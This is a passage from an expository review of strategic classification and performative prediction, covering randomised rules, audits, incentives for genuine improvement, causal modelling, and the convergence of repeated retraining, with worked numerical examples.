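Suppose again that acceptance is worth 2 units and each point costs 0.2. Let the chance of acceptance be zero at a score of 55 and rise by 10 percentage points with each point, reaching 100% at 65. An extra point then adds at most 0.2 units to an applicant's expected benefit, which is no more than it costs, so nobody raises their score.

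This lottery accepts 30% of the unqualified applicants at 58 and rejects 30% of the qualified ones at 62. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it gets 2.5% of decisions wrong, while a fixed cutoff of 70 gets none wrong. But the fixed cutoff makes qualified people who started between 60 and 70 spend an average of 1 unit each, and they spend nothing under the lottery.

Braverman and Garg combine the two considerations in a measure called efficiency, which is accuracy minus what qualified people spend on manipulation, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1. The lottery's efficiency is 0.975 and the cutoff's is 0.95. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions on costs, some rule always achieves the highest possible efficiency without giving anyone a reason to change their features. The proof fails if the decision-maker gives people's spending less weight than accuracy.

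Judged on accuracy alone, a random rule can also beat every fixed rule when no cutoff is high enough to separate the qualified from the unqualified. For example, as books get cheaper, a school that counts them must keep raising its cutoff, eventually beyond the number a home can hold. In Braverman and Garg's simplest example, half of the population is unqualified and has a score of 1, and the other half is qualified and has a score of 2, the highest possible. The burden of moving from 1 to 2 is half the benefit of acceptance. Every fixed rule therefore accepts everyone or rejects everyone, so it is right 50% of the time. A rule that accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1 gives nobody a reason to move, and it is right 75% of the time.

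Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the comparison to any number of features. The best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because a decision-maker can give a single rule a probability of 100%. It is better if the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good fixed rules that people can't game at the same time.

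Suppose a school tosses a coin for each applicant to decide whether to count books or concert tickets, and a family could fake either for 1.25 units. Under a fixed rule, the family would fake whichever one counted, because a place is worth 2 units. Under the coin toss, it fakes neither, because faking one raises its chance of a place by only 50 percentage points, which is worth 1 unit, and faking both costs 2.5 units.

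Lotteries give different decisions to applicants with identical features, which the law may forbid. They also tempt the decision-maker to break its promise to use them. If the lottery from 55 to 65 works, everyone applies with their original score, and the decision-maker could then get every decision right by applying a cutoff of 60 instead. Braverman and Garg prove that the decision-maker faces a temptation of this kind whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one.

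They suggest making the features noisier instead. In the example with two scores, suppose that half of the people at 1 appear as 2 by chance, much as a weak student can get lucky in an exam. A fixed rule that accepts everyone who appears as 2 then offers the same odds as the lottery and is also right 75% of the time. Unlike the lottery, it treats people with the same result the same way. The decision-maker also can't secretly go back to using the cleaner information, because it never receives that information. Without manipulation, the same noise could only reduce accuracy.

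Noise can also help when groups face different manipulation costs. Braverman and Garg give an example with two equally qualified groups in which the most accurate single cutoff is less accurate for the smaller group, whether that group's costs are higher or lower. With enough noise, nobody in either group gains by manipulating, so the difference in costs has no effect and the rule is equally accurate for both. For some costs, overall accuracy also rises. These results cover only one feature, and the right amount of noise depends on the costs.

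A lottery of this kind requires people to respond before they know the result of the draw. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) explain in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that this can hurt a decision-maker who is still learning. In the worst case, a learner who hides the draw makes more mistakes than the best fixed rule would, and the excess grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the learner reveals the drawn rule before the agent responds, the excess need grow only like the square root of the number of rounds. Even so, over enough rounds the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the number of changes an agent can make, as Ahmadi and colleagues had shown for methods without randomness.

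### Choosing whom to inspect

A lottery reduces the reward for a higher score even when the score is genuine, while an audit that works properly reduces it only for people who lied.

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) consider an agency that allocates help, such as housing for homeless people. The agency has some facts on record but must ask applicants for others, such as a history of drug use. Lying itself carries no penalty in this model, so without audits the agency can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring everything applicants report about themselves.

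Now suppose the agency audits some reports. If the help is worth 1, and a liar who fails an audit loses it and pays a fine c, the average gain from lying is

1 − (1 + c) × (probability of an audit).

Lying stops being worthwhile when the probability of being caught reaches 1/(1 + c), where c is the fine divided by the value of the help. That probability is 50% if the fine equals the value of the help, and 20% if the fine is four times as large.

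When everyone above a threshold receives help, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if it puts the applicant above the threshold but the agency's records don't rule out that the applicant is actually below it. Every lie that clears the threshold earns the same help, so if the agency audited some lies less often, applicants would choose those. Auditing claims that the records confirm would be a waste.

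The problem is harder when places are scarce, because the place of an exposed liar goes to someone else. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard even with four applicants. Auditing winners at random still works if the agency can carry out enough audits. For example, with 100 places, 20 audits and a fine worth four times as much as a place, nobody gains by lying.

Some applicants could also qualify honestly if they made the effort. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds this option. For example, a rejected borrower can pay off debts instead of hiding them. If every applicant values a loan equally, a borrower prefers improving to lying when the audit probability multiplied by the loss from failing an audit is at least the cost of improving. Auditing all accepted applicants with equal probability is best both for a bank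 that wants to maximize profit and for one that wants to maximize the number of people who prefer improving. Even a bank that cares only about profit may do best by spending part of its audit budget on subsidizing improvement.

### When a fake stops paying

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, design the scoring rule and the audits together. In their model a fake has its own cost, such as the price of a forged document, and the decision-maker can check some features more often than others. When costs rise in proportion to the size of the change, an audit deters a fake exactly when

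pΔ ≥ D.

Here p is the probability of detection, and Δ is what the applicant loses if caught, including the value of acceptance. D is the gain from faking, which is the cost of qualifying honestly minus the cost of the fake. If qualifying honestly costs more than acceptance is worth, D is the value of acceptance minus the cost of the fake, and an applicant who gives up faking drops out instead of improving.

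Their example is a lender that scores income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant can raise income honestly or fake it, can earn the credential but not fake it, and can only fake the assets. Acceptance is worth 1, rejection 0 and exposure −1, so Δ is 2. The applicant has four ways to reach the cutoff:

| Route | Cost without audits | Cost at 5% detection | Cost at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
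| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At 5% detection, the applicant does best by faking assets. At 40%, the same applicant does best by earning the credential. The gain from faking is 0.3 for income and 0.4 for assets, so detection rates of 15% and 20%, respectively, would have been enough to deter it. Differences in auditing alone could therefore lead people to fake when applying to a school and improve when applying to a bank, even if both used the same rule and each change took the same effort.

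The lender must check for both fake assets and fake income. If it detects 20% of fake assets but only 5% of fake incomes, the applicant fakes income for 0.4. When applicants have different but overlapping sets of possible fakes and the number of inspections is capped, finding the best allocation of inspections is NP-hard. A fast method exists if the decision-maker can buy unlimited inspections at a fixed price and wants only to deter fakes.

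Audits can let a scoring rule use a feature it would otherwise have to ignore. In Braverman and Garg's example with two scores, the lottery was right 75% of the time. If Δ is again 2, a detection rate of 25% removes the gain from faking a score of 2. A fixed rule backed by audits that never err would then be right every time.

Eliminating all faking may still cost too much, because people differ in how much they lose if caught. If the gain from faking is 0.4, a detection rate of 20% deters someone who would lose 2, but deterring someone who would lose only 1 requires 40%. A firm that must check everyone at the same rate should stop raising that rate when deterring more people would cost more than it saves, so the best policy may leave some faking.

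### False accusations

Real audits sometimes accuse honest people. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified and the other half can get in only by faking, at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1, and exposure costs 8, made up of the lost acceptance and a fine of 7. Faking stops paying at a detection rate of 10%. Suppose also that the audit flags an honest applicant one-fifth as often as it detects a fake, with the same penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's formula then gives these results:

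| Detection rate | Response | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unqualified people fake | 50% |
| 9% | Unqualified people fake | 53.6% |
| 10% | Nobody fakes | 99% |
| 50% | Nobody fakes | 95% |
| 70% | Qualified people stop applying | 50% |

The best detection rate is the lowest one that stops the faking, which here is 10%. Higher rates deter nobody else and produce more false accusations. Above 62.5%, the risk of a false accusation outweighs the value of acceptance, so honest people stay away.

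The decision-maker must also choose between frequent checks and harsh penalties. Deterrence depends only on pΔ, the detection rate multiplied by the loss from being caught, so a 10% detection rate with a loss of 8 deters as well as a 40% rate with a loss of 2. A firm prefers the harsher policy, which needs fewer checks and wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants instead of 8%. If the firm doesn't bear the harm to people it falsely accuses, it will choose the heaviest penalty the law allows. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti connect this result to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment.

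A social planner, who also counts the harm to the accused, can prefer milder penalties and more checking. This assumes that harm rises faster than the penalty, which seems reasonable for penalties large enough to ruin someone. If the harm is half the square of the loss, a loss of 8 does 32 units of harm and a loss of 2 does 2 units. The average harm per honest applicant is then 0.64 under the harsh policy and 0.16 under the mild one. If harm were equal to the loss, the average would be 0.16 under both, and the planner would prefer the firm's harsh policy because it needs fewer checks. When harm grows as the square of the loss, the planner's ideal penalty doesn't depend on the gain from faking, so the planner responds to a larger gain by checking more often.

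Keeping the audit rate secret usually doesn't help. If the lender detects 20% of fake assets but applicants believe it detects 5%, they keep faking and the lender pays for checks that don't deter them. Secrecy would deter more people only if they overestimated the risk, which can't happen in the model. The decision-maker can publish the rate and still choose at random whom to inspect.

### What an audit can verify

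Every audit needs a fact that an inspector can establish. Estornell and colleagues assume, in their model of honest improvement, that an audit reliably reveals an applicant's true features. That is a reasonable approximation for income, which payslips and tax records document, but less so for drug use if the evidence is what a caseworker hears from the applicant's acquaintances. When the evidence is weaker, auditors miss more lies, falsely accuse more applicants, or both.

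An audit also checks the feature rather than the target. If parents bought 100 books and reported them, the school's inspector would find all 100. Their report was true, so no penalty for lying would deter them. The school would have to ask about something closer to the child's promise, such as whether the child had read the books, and then find a way to check the answer. An inspector may have no independent fact against which to check a claim about an inner state, such as feeling content.

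## Rewarding real improvement

If buying 100 books made a child a better student, the school would have no problem with parents who did so and reported it honestly. A decision-maker can therefore try to steer people's changes rather than prevent them, by choosing a rule under which their best response is to improve. Audits help by making dishonesty less worthwhile, but a good choice of features and weights can sometimes be enough without them.

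### Studying, cheating and copying

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model an agent who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action can raise one or more features. The decision-maker sees the features but not the actions. If xⱼ is the effort the agent puts into action j, feature i has the value

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …),

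where αⱼᵢ is the amount that a unit of action j contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The agent picks the division of effort that gives the highest score.

Their main example is a student whose grade depends on an exam and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 marks to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the exam only, and an hour of copying answers from the internet adds 3 marks to the homework only. The student cheats if only the exam counts and copies if only the homework counts. But if each counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 marks to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. Any weight on the exam between one third and two thirds has the same effect.

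A teacher can tell whether such weights exist by working out how long a student would have to cheat and copy to get the same marks as from an hour of studying. Here it would take 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total, so such weights exist. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, it would take only 48 minutes. The student could then use the other 12 minutes to raise the marks further by cheating or copying, so no weights would induce studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a decision-maker can induce a given mix of actions exactly when the agent can't replace any part of it with less effort and still do at least as well on every feature.

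If some rule induces the mix and never lowers the score for better features, a weighted sum of the features also induces it, and an efficient algorithm can find the weights. But choosing the best mix that a rule could induce can be NP-hard.

In this example, counting homework makes studying worthwhile, because studying raises both marks at once. A rule designed only to resist gaming would give homework little weight, because students can easily copy it. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a restaurant review site could use the same idea. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food brings both good reviews and real visitors.

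In this model, the decision-maker names the actions it wants instead of predicting a target, and it must already know how much each action adds to each feature.

### Defining improvement by its effect

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement by what happens to the target. For a classifier f, it is

I(f) = E[target after people respond to f] − E[target before].

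A classifier incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, it can be positive even when many people game the classifier. For example, a rule might lead 100 families to buy books. If 30 of the children gain 2 points of real ability and the other 70 gain nothing, I(f) is 0.6 for that group.

Calculating I(f) requires knowing what causes what. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or people who are already better engineers may contribute more. As with the school's books, past records can't show which is true, but the company's rule produces better engineers only if contributing improves them.

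Their main theorem is that designing a rule that incentivises improvement is at least as hard as working out such causal directions. The proof assumes a tool that takes data about a population and the effort each change requires, and either returns a rule with a positive I(f) or reports that none exists. Suppose an analyst knows that contributions and skill are linked, but not in which direction. The analyst could set skill as the target and specify that changing contributions takes no effort, while changing anything else directly takes too much to be worthwhile. The tool would return a rule if contributions build skill, and report that none exists if skill leads to contributions. Repeating this for each linked pair of variables would reveal every direction.

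The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. Observational data generally can't show which of two variables causes the other, so a successful designer must have learned this some other way, such as from an experiment.

### Why scoring only causes is not the answer

Scoring only the features that cause the target is neither necessary nor sufficient for rewarding real improvement.

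A score can encourage real improvement without rewarding a causal feature, because people may change a non-causal feature by changing its cause. An exam mark doesn't cause understanding, but students may study to raise it. In a formula from Miller and colleagues, the result depends on how much effort studying and cheating take together. In one example that fits the formula, raising the mark by 1 point takes 0.625 units of effort without any studying and 0.5 units with an extra half-unit of studying. A rule that rewards only the mark then increases understanding by 0.5. If studying instead leaves less time for cheating, the same rule can lead the student to study less, and understanding falls by 0.5.

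Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, show why scoring causes isn't sufficient. They imagine a car insurer that can't observe how carefully its customers drive. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches people how motorcyclists behave, which prevents some accidents, but it also makes them more reckless. Buying a new car prevents no accidents in itself, but people drive more carefully to protect it. Many minivan drivers are cautious parents, though buying a minivan for the discount makes nobody more cautious. In the units of their example:

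| Feature | Its own effect on safety | Change in safety if the insurer rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 0 | +2 |
| Drives a minivan | 0 | 0 |
| Has a motorcycle licence | +1 | −1 |

Under this formula, the rule that makes driving safest rewards car ownership and penalises the licence, with a penalty half as large as the reward. A rule based on the true causes would reward only the licence. An insurer that cared only about accurate prices might want to count the minivan. When the decision-maker can't see some of the causes, it may have to choose between predicting well, improving behaviour and learning what causes the outcome.

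### Learning causes from responses

Past data can't settle these questions, but the insurer can learn from how outcomes change when it publishes a new rule. Shavit and colleagues use this to get around the theorem of Miller and colleagues. The insurer first records the average outcome when it rewards nothing. It then rewards each feature on its own and records how much the average changes. In the example, the changes in the three trials would be +2, 0 and −1. When suitably rescaled, these numbers are the weights of the rule that improves safety most. The insurer doesn't need to know what actions its customers can take or how many unobserved causes there are, and it can run all the trials at once on separate groups.

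During the trials, the insurer's prices are much less accurate. Each trial must also last until the outcomes are known, so Shavit and colleagues recommend the method for targets such as short-term creditworthiness rather than long-term professional success.

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) treats changes in the published rule as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the features. The analyst first estimates how the features respond to the rule, then how the outcome responds to the feature changes that the rule caused.

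A decision-maker may learn which features cause success even without planned trials. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker that periodically refits its rule to the latest data. Suppose a university finds that high-school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. If the two always go together, the university can't tell from the data how to divide the weight between them. Once applicants start renting expensive cars for the visit day, cars stop predicting success, and the next version of the rule gives them less weight. If applicants instead work for better grades, and the work helps them at university, grades keep their weight.

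This requires the changes to be real, because a student who cheats on an exam doesn't show whether mastering the material would have helped. The target must also be a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and changing one feature must not alter the others. Finally, the decision-maker must see everyone's outcome after the change, including those of the people it rejected.

People have to change a feature before the decision-maker can learn its effect. Bechavod and colleagues give an example with two features, where the second matters twice as much as the first but the initial rule favours the first. Everyone therefore changes only the first, and the data contain no evidence about the second. A standard way of choosing among equally good fits then gives the second feature a weight of zero, so nobody ever has a reason to change it. They propose giving large weights to features that nobody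 has changed yet. This eventually reveals the effect of every feature, but it may temporarily reward changes to features that turn out not to matter.

### When people don't know what will help

The people being scored may be just as unsure about causes. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, model agents who are uncertain about either the rule or the strength of the causal links, and who look for the cheapest way to pass with a chosen probability. In the simplest case, the effort an agent puts into a feature is proportional to

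μ / (k₁ + k₂σ²),

where μ is how much the agent expects the feature to contribute to the score, σ² is the agent's uncertainty about that contribution, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. People therefore favour changes that they expect to help a lot and feel sure about, which may not be the changes the decision-maker wants.

The researchers illustrate this with heart disease, using causal links from a survey of medical experts. A doctor wants patients to drink less, eat better, exercise and stop smoking, but can reliably observe only diabetes, blood fats, blood pressure and obesity. Suppose the doctor's rule uses only blood pressure and the patient knows this. If every change is equally hard, simulated patients put about 1.6 times as much effort into lifestyle as into lowering their blood pressure directly, by the paper's measure. Because lifestyle affects blood pressure, the rule rewards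 better habits even though it doesn't include them.

When patients are less sure which measurements count, they put a smaller share of their effort into lifestyle changes. A better diet affects several measurements at once, so its value depends on several uncertain weights, and treating a single condition becomes the safer choice. In this case, keeping the weights secret weakens the incentive for the changes the doctor prefers.

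### Assuming that the old pattern holds

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the original relation between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features, which avoids sorting features into causal and non-causal ones. Under this assumption, if 70% of borrowers with certain features repay, someone who acquires those features also has a 70% chance of repaying.

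Real improvement changes the case for raising a cutoff. Suppose the decision-maker still wants applicants with scores of at least 60, and people can climb up to 10 points, but each point is now a real gain in ability. Cutoffs of 60 and 70 are both perfectly accurate. But with a cutoff of 60, everyone who starts between 50 and 60 becomes qualified, while a cutoff of 70 makes nobody newly qualified and forces people who were already qualified to climb further. Shrivastava and colleagues prove for a single feature that, when outcomes are uncertain, the most accurate cutoff lies in the range from the naive one to the one designed for pure gaming.

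They compared three kinds of rule on several datasets. On a set of American income records, the results were:

| Rule | People who changed features | People who became qualified | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Expects only gaming | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
| Expects improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

On another income dataset, however, the rule designed to anticipate only gaming had a slightly lower error rate than the one designed to anticipate improvement (15.5% against 15.8%).

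The researchers simulated both the responses and the improvements, using a formula fitted to the original data to decide who became qualified. The experiment therefore can't show whether the pattern in that data would hold once people responded. In the school example, the same assumption would treat a child as more promising for each additional book at home, even if nobody read it. If the formula is hard to estimate, Shrivastava and colleagues recommend the rule designed for gaming alone, which in their model never makes more mistakes than the best rule that ignores responses. However, that rule produced the fewest improvements in the table.

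### Promotion and relegation

If faking a feature is easier than earning it, and both have the same effect on the score, people who face a single decision will fake it. Repeated decisions can change this because skills last longer than fakes. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of levels with increasing rewards. In each round, a person's score determines whether they move up, move down or stay at the same level.

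Suppose honest improvement takes c⁺ units of effort per point and gaming takes c⁻. A fraction γ of the agent's skill survives to the next round, and the agent values a benefit in the next round at β times the same benefit now. A point of skill earned now saves some effort in the next round, so in the long run it takes only (1 − βγ)c⁺ units. If this is more than c⁻, no set of levels can induce improvement. When β and γ are both 0.8, the long-run effort is 36% of c⁺, so honest improvement can compete with gaming that takes half of c⁺.

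Huang and colleagues also assume that each promotion boosts skill, as when a teacher pays more attention to a student who did well in the last exam. Suppose each level above the first adds 2 points per round and people keep 80% of their skill from one round to the next. They can then hold a skill of 10 at the second level without further effort, because they lose 2 points and gain 2 each round. At the third level they can hold 20. If thresholds follow this spacing, promotions are rewarding enough and gaming isn't too easy, people can climb to any level through honest effort alone. If the thresholds are too close together, people cheat their way up and rely on the boosts for skill. Without any boost, the ladder can sustain only a limited amount of skill.

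Cheating can lead to real improvement. In one simulation where cheating was easy, an agent cheated its way up all five levels, then slipped back and cheated its way up again several times. It gained so much skill from these boosts that a single honest effort was enough to stay at the top.

The design is sensitive to errors in the designer's assumptions about people. Huang and colleagues simulated a lender, starting from real credit scores. When the lender overestimated skill retention by 10%, everyone gamed the score and the lender lost 82% of the value it would otherwise have gained. When it underestimated the difficulty of honest effort by 30%, 99% of people gamed the score. Errors in the opposite direction did little harm, so a cautious designer should assume that people forget quickly and find improvement difficult. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*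 (2026) also finds that classifier design alone can lead people to improve over the long run.

### What it costs in accuracy

A rule that ignores non-causal features discards information. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* identifies a case in which this does no harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that borrowers from wealthy families repay if they earn at least 40 and others repay only if they earn at least 60. The bank can't see family wealth, but education is a clue to it. If borrowers are willing to raise their incomes by 20, the bank can ignore education and require an income of 60. Everyone who started at 40 or more reaches 60 and repays, and everyone who started below 40 would have defaulted. If borrowers are willing to raise their incomes by only 10, the same rule wrongly rejects those from wealthy families who started between 40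 and 50.

Often no level of income guarantees repayment. The paper shows that a rule based only on causes then loses some accuracy, but the loss has a limit. The loss has no such limit for a rule that also uses education and was trained on old data, because borrowers can acquire qualifications without becoming more likely to repay. The stricter causal rule can even benefit borrowers if it leads them to raise their incomes instead of taking loans they later default on.

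The accuracy at stake also depends on how many people respond. Shavit and colleagues split the prediction error into the error on people's original features and the error in predicting the effects of their changes. The first part dominates when hardly anyone responds, so it makes sense to give weight to useful correlations, but causal effects matter more when nearly everyone responds.

*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (2023) finds that when candidates compete for places, the best selection rule must trade off choosing the strongest candidates against motivating candidates to improve, because one set of weights has to serve both purposes. Some groups may also have less incentive to improve than others. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (2025) reports earlier work in which equalising acceptance rates widened this gap, and proposes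 limiting the gap directly, which somewhat reduces accuracy or welfare.

### Agreeing on what counts

All these methods need someone to define improvement, and those that learn from people's responses must also measure the target again after people have changed. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling a response "gaming" or "improvement" often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the decision-maker's point of view. Their definition also ignores motive, which might matter if the target were moral quality.

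Agreement about the target may not settle which changes to reward. Medication and a better diet can both lower the risk of heart disease, so both count as improvement, but the doctor in Efthymiou and colleagues' example prefers the diet. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want teachers to teach more, work harder and work more effectively, and nobody defends cheating. The other three are coaching, shifting time between topics and aligning lessons with the test, and whether they count as improvement depends on what the test was supposed to measure.

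## Retraining on responses, and committing to rely less on the data

To reward improvement, a decision-maker must know or find out how people's changes affect the target. Many organisations do something simpler: when a model's predictions get worse, they refit it to recent data, which already reflect people's responses. Retraining sometimes settles on a rule that needs no further changes, and sometimes swings between two rules forever. Even when it settles, a decision-maker can often do better with a rule that relies less on the data.

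### A scholarship that depends on a test

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) analyse a model simple enough to work through by hand. One of their examples is a college that awards scholarships based on a test score. Each student has a true quality, q, which is also the score the student would get without special preparation. Each also has a manipulation ability, a, which reflects skill at taking tests and access to coaching. The award is w times the score, plus a constant, so w is the weight the rule puts on the data. The college wants the award to match q and measures its error as the squared difference.

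Raising the score by b points increases a student's award by wb and costs the student b²/(2a). The best response is b = wa, so the college sees the score

x = q + wa.

A higher weight leads students to raise their scores more, and those with the greatest ability raise them most. In the model, this preparation is pure gaming and leaves q unchanged.

Suppose that quality and ability are uncorrelated, and let k be the variance of ability divided by the variance of quality. (Frankel and Kartik use k for the square root of this ratio.) With the best constant, the college's error as a share of the variance of quality is

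(1 − w)² + kw⁴.

The first term is the error from giving strong and weak students awards that are too similar, which happens when the weight is low. The second is the error from rewarding manipulation. It grows quickly with the weight because a higher weight makes students manipulate more and also passes more of that manipulation on to the award.

If the college collected its data before the test counted toward awards, it would find that scores match quality perfectly and set w to 1. With k = 1, its error would then be 1, the same as if it ignored the test and gave every student the same award.

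Now suppose the college learns each student's true quality from later grades and refits its rule every year. If last year's weight was w, the weight that best fits the new data is

1/(1 + kw²).

With k = 1, the first years go as follows:

| Year | Published weight | Error after students respond | Weight that best fits the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.800 |
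| 3 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.610 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.291 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.356 | 0.653 |
| Eventually | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.682 |

When the weight on the score is high, students manipulate their scores more, so the refitted rule relies less on the score. Students then manipulate less, the next year's scores look more reliable, and the weight goes back up. The swings shrink until the weight settles at 0.682. Frankel and Kartik report this final weight, and the other figures are calculations from their formulas.

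### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues define the general version of this process. In the scholarship example, the model's parameters θ are just w and the constant. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a single case z. With D(θ) again standing for the data that a population produces in response to θ, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

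The performatively optimal model minimises this risk. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ*).

A test of stability compares all models on the same data, while a test of optimality compares each model on the data that results from its own use. With k = 1, the weight 0.682 is stable because no other weight better fits the scores that students produce in response to it. It isn't optimal, because the weight of 0.610 in year 4 had a lower error once students had responded to that weight.

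Frankel and Kartik point out that a stable rule is what would result if the college and the students chose at the same time, each doing the best they could given the other's choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The optimal rule requires the college to commit first.

A decision-maker can check whether a model is stable by deploying it and retraining once. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because that depends on how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

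### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if three conditions hold:

- The population reacts weakly. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance that cases would have to move to turn one set into the other.
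- The loss is smooth. Moving a case by a distance d changes the slope of the loss, as a function of the model, by at most βd. The slope also changes gradually as the model changes.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that as a function of the model it is shaped like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere.

The reaction is weak enough if ε is less than γ/β.

The proof follows two models, a distance d apart, through one round of retraining. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Each new model minimizes its average loss, so it lies where the slope is zero. Since the curvature of the loss is at least γ, a change of βεd in the slope can move the minimum by at most βεd/γ. The new models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones. If this factor is less than 1, repeated retraining brings all possible models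 towards a single model that retraining leaves unchanged.

The factor also determines how quickly retraining approaches the stable model. Reducing the distance to it a thousandfold takes about 10 rounds if the factor is 0.5, 66 if it is 0.9 and nearly 700 if it is 0.99. For a college that retrains once a year, only the first would be of much use. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the same factor determines whether a decision-maker can attach reliable margins of error to the predictions once the system has settled.

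If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the model is a single number θ used to predict every case, the loss is the squared error, and every case equals 1 + εθ. For this loss β equals γ, so the theorem requires ε to be less than 1. If ε is 0.5, retraining from zero gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the stable value of 2. If ε is 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. If ε is 2, a stable model exists at −1, but retraining from zero moves away from it, giving 1, 3, 7 and so on.

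Strong convexity matters even when the population hardly reacts. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, so the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. Whichever end the decision-maker picks, the data shift slightly and make the other end better, so retraining alternates between the two forever. A loss with a sharp corner can have the same effect.

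Sudden jumps in the population's response can also rule out a stable model. Suppose every case equals 1 when the model θ is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between θ = 0, which produces cases equal to 1, and θ = 1, which produces cases equal to 0.

The theorem doesn't cover the scholarship example because the squared error is not strongly convex for every individual score. A score of zero, for instance, carries no information about the right weight. But the retraining formula leads to a similar condition. Near the stable weight w, each round multiplies the remaining distance by 2(1 − w) and reverses its direction. With k = 1 this factor is 0.64, so the swings die out. The factor reaches 1 at k = 4, and for larger k the swings continue.

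With k = 10, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.887 and 0.113. The error is 6.2 in the years with the higher weight, so the college would do far better to ignore the test. In the other years the error is 0.79. If the college moves only halfway to the refitted weight each year, the weight settles at the stable value of 0.393, with an error of 0.607.

Perdomo and colleagues study a similar method, repeated gradient descent, which takes one small step towards a better fit in each round. Their guarantee for this method requires people to react less strongly to the score than their guarantee for full retraining does. They leave open whether this is a real difference between the methods or a limitation of their proof.

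### The simulated credit test

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, in which about 45% of borrowers had defaulted. The simulated bank predicted default from ten features using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. Borrowers could change three of the features: the share of available credit they used, the number of open credit lines, and the number of real estate loans. Each borrower changed each of these by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. Their default outcomes stayed the same as in the original data.

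Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when ε was large. In a simpler version with two features, the stable model for a small ε was close to the optimal one. The theoretical limit on ε for repeated gradient descent was conservative, since the method converged for small values of ε even though every value tested was above the limit.

This test simulates the responses, and it also leaves out the main difficulty in the scholarship example, which is that students move by different amounts and the college can't tell whether a high score comes from quality or from coaching. In the test, all the borrowers who faced a given model moved by the same amount, so the differences between them stayed the same, and a bank that knew the shift could subtract it.

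### Choosing among several models at random

Finding a stable model is hard in general when the population reacts too strongly for the convergence theorem to apply. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once the factor εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This remains true when the loss is squared error and the data shift in proportion to the model. The result concerns the worst case for models with many parameters. But the scholarship rule has a single weight, so the college could find its stable value by solving one equation.

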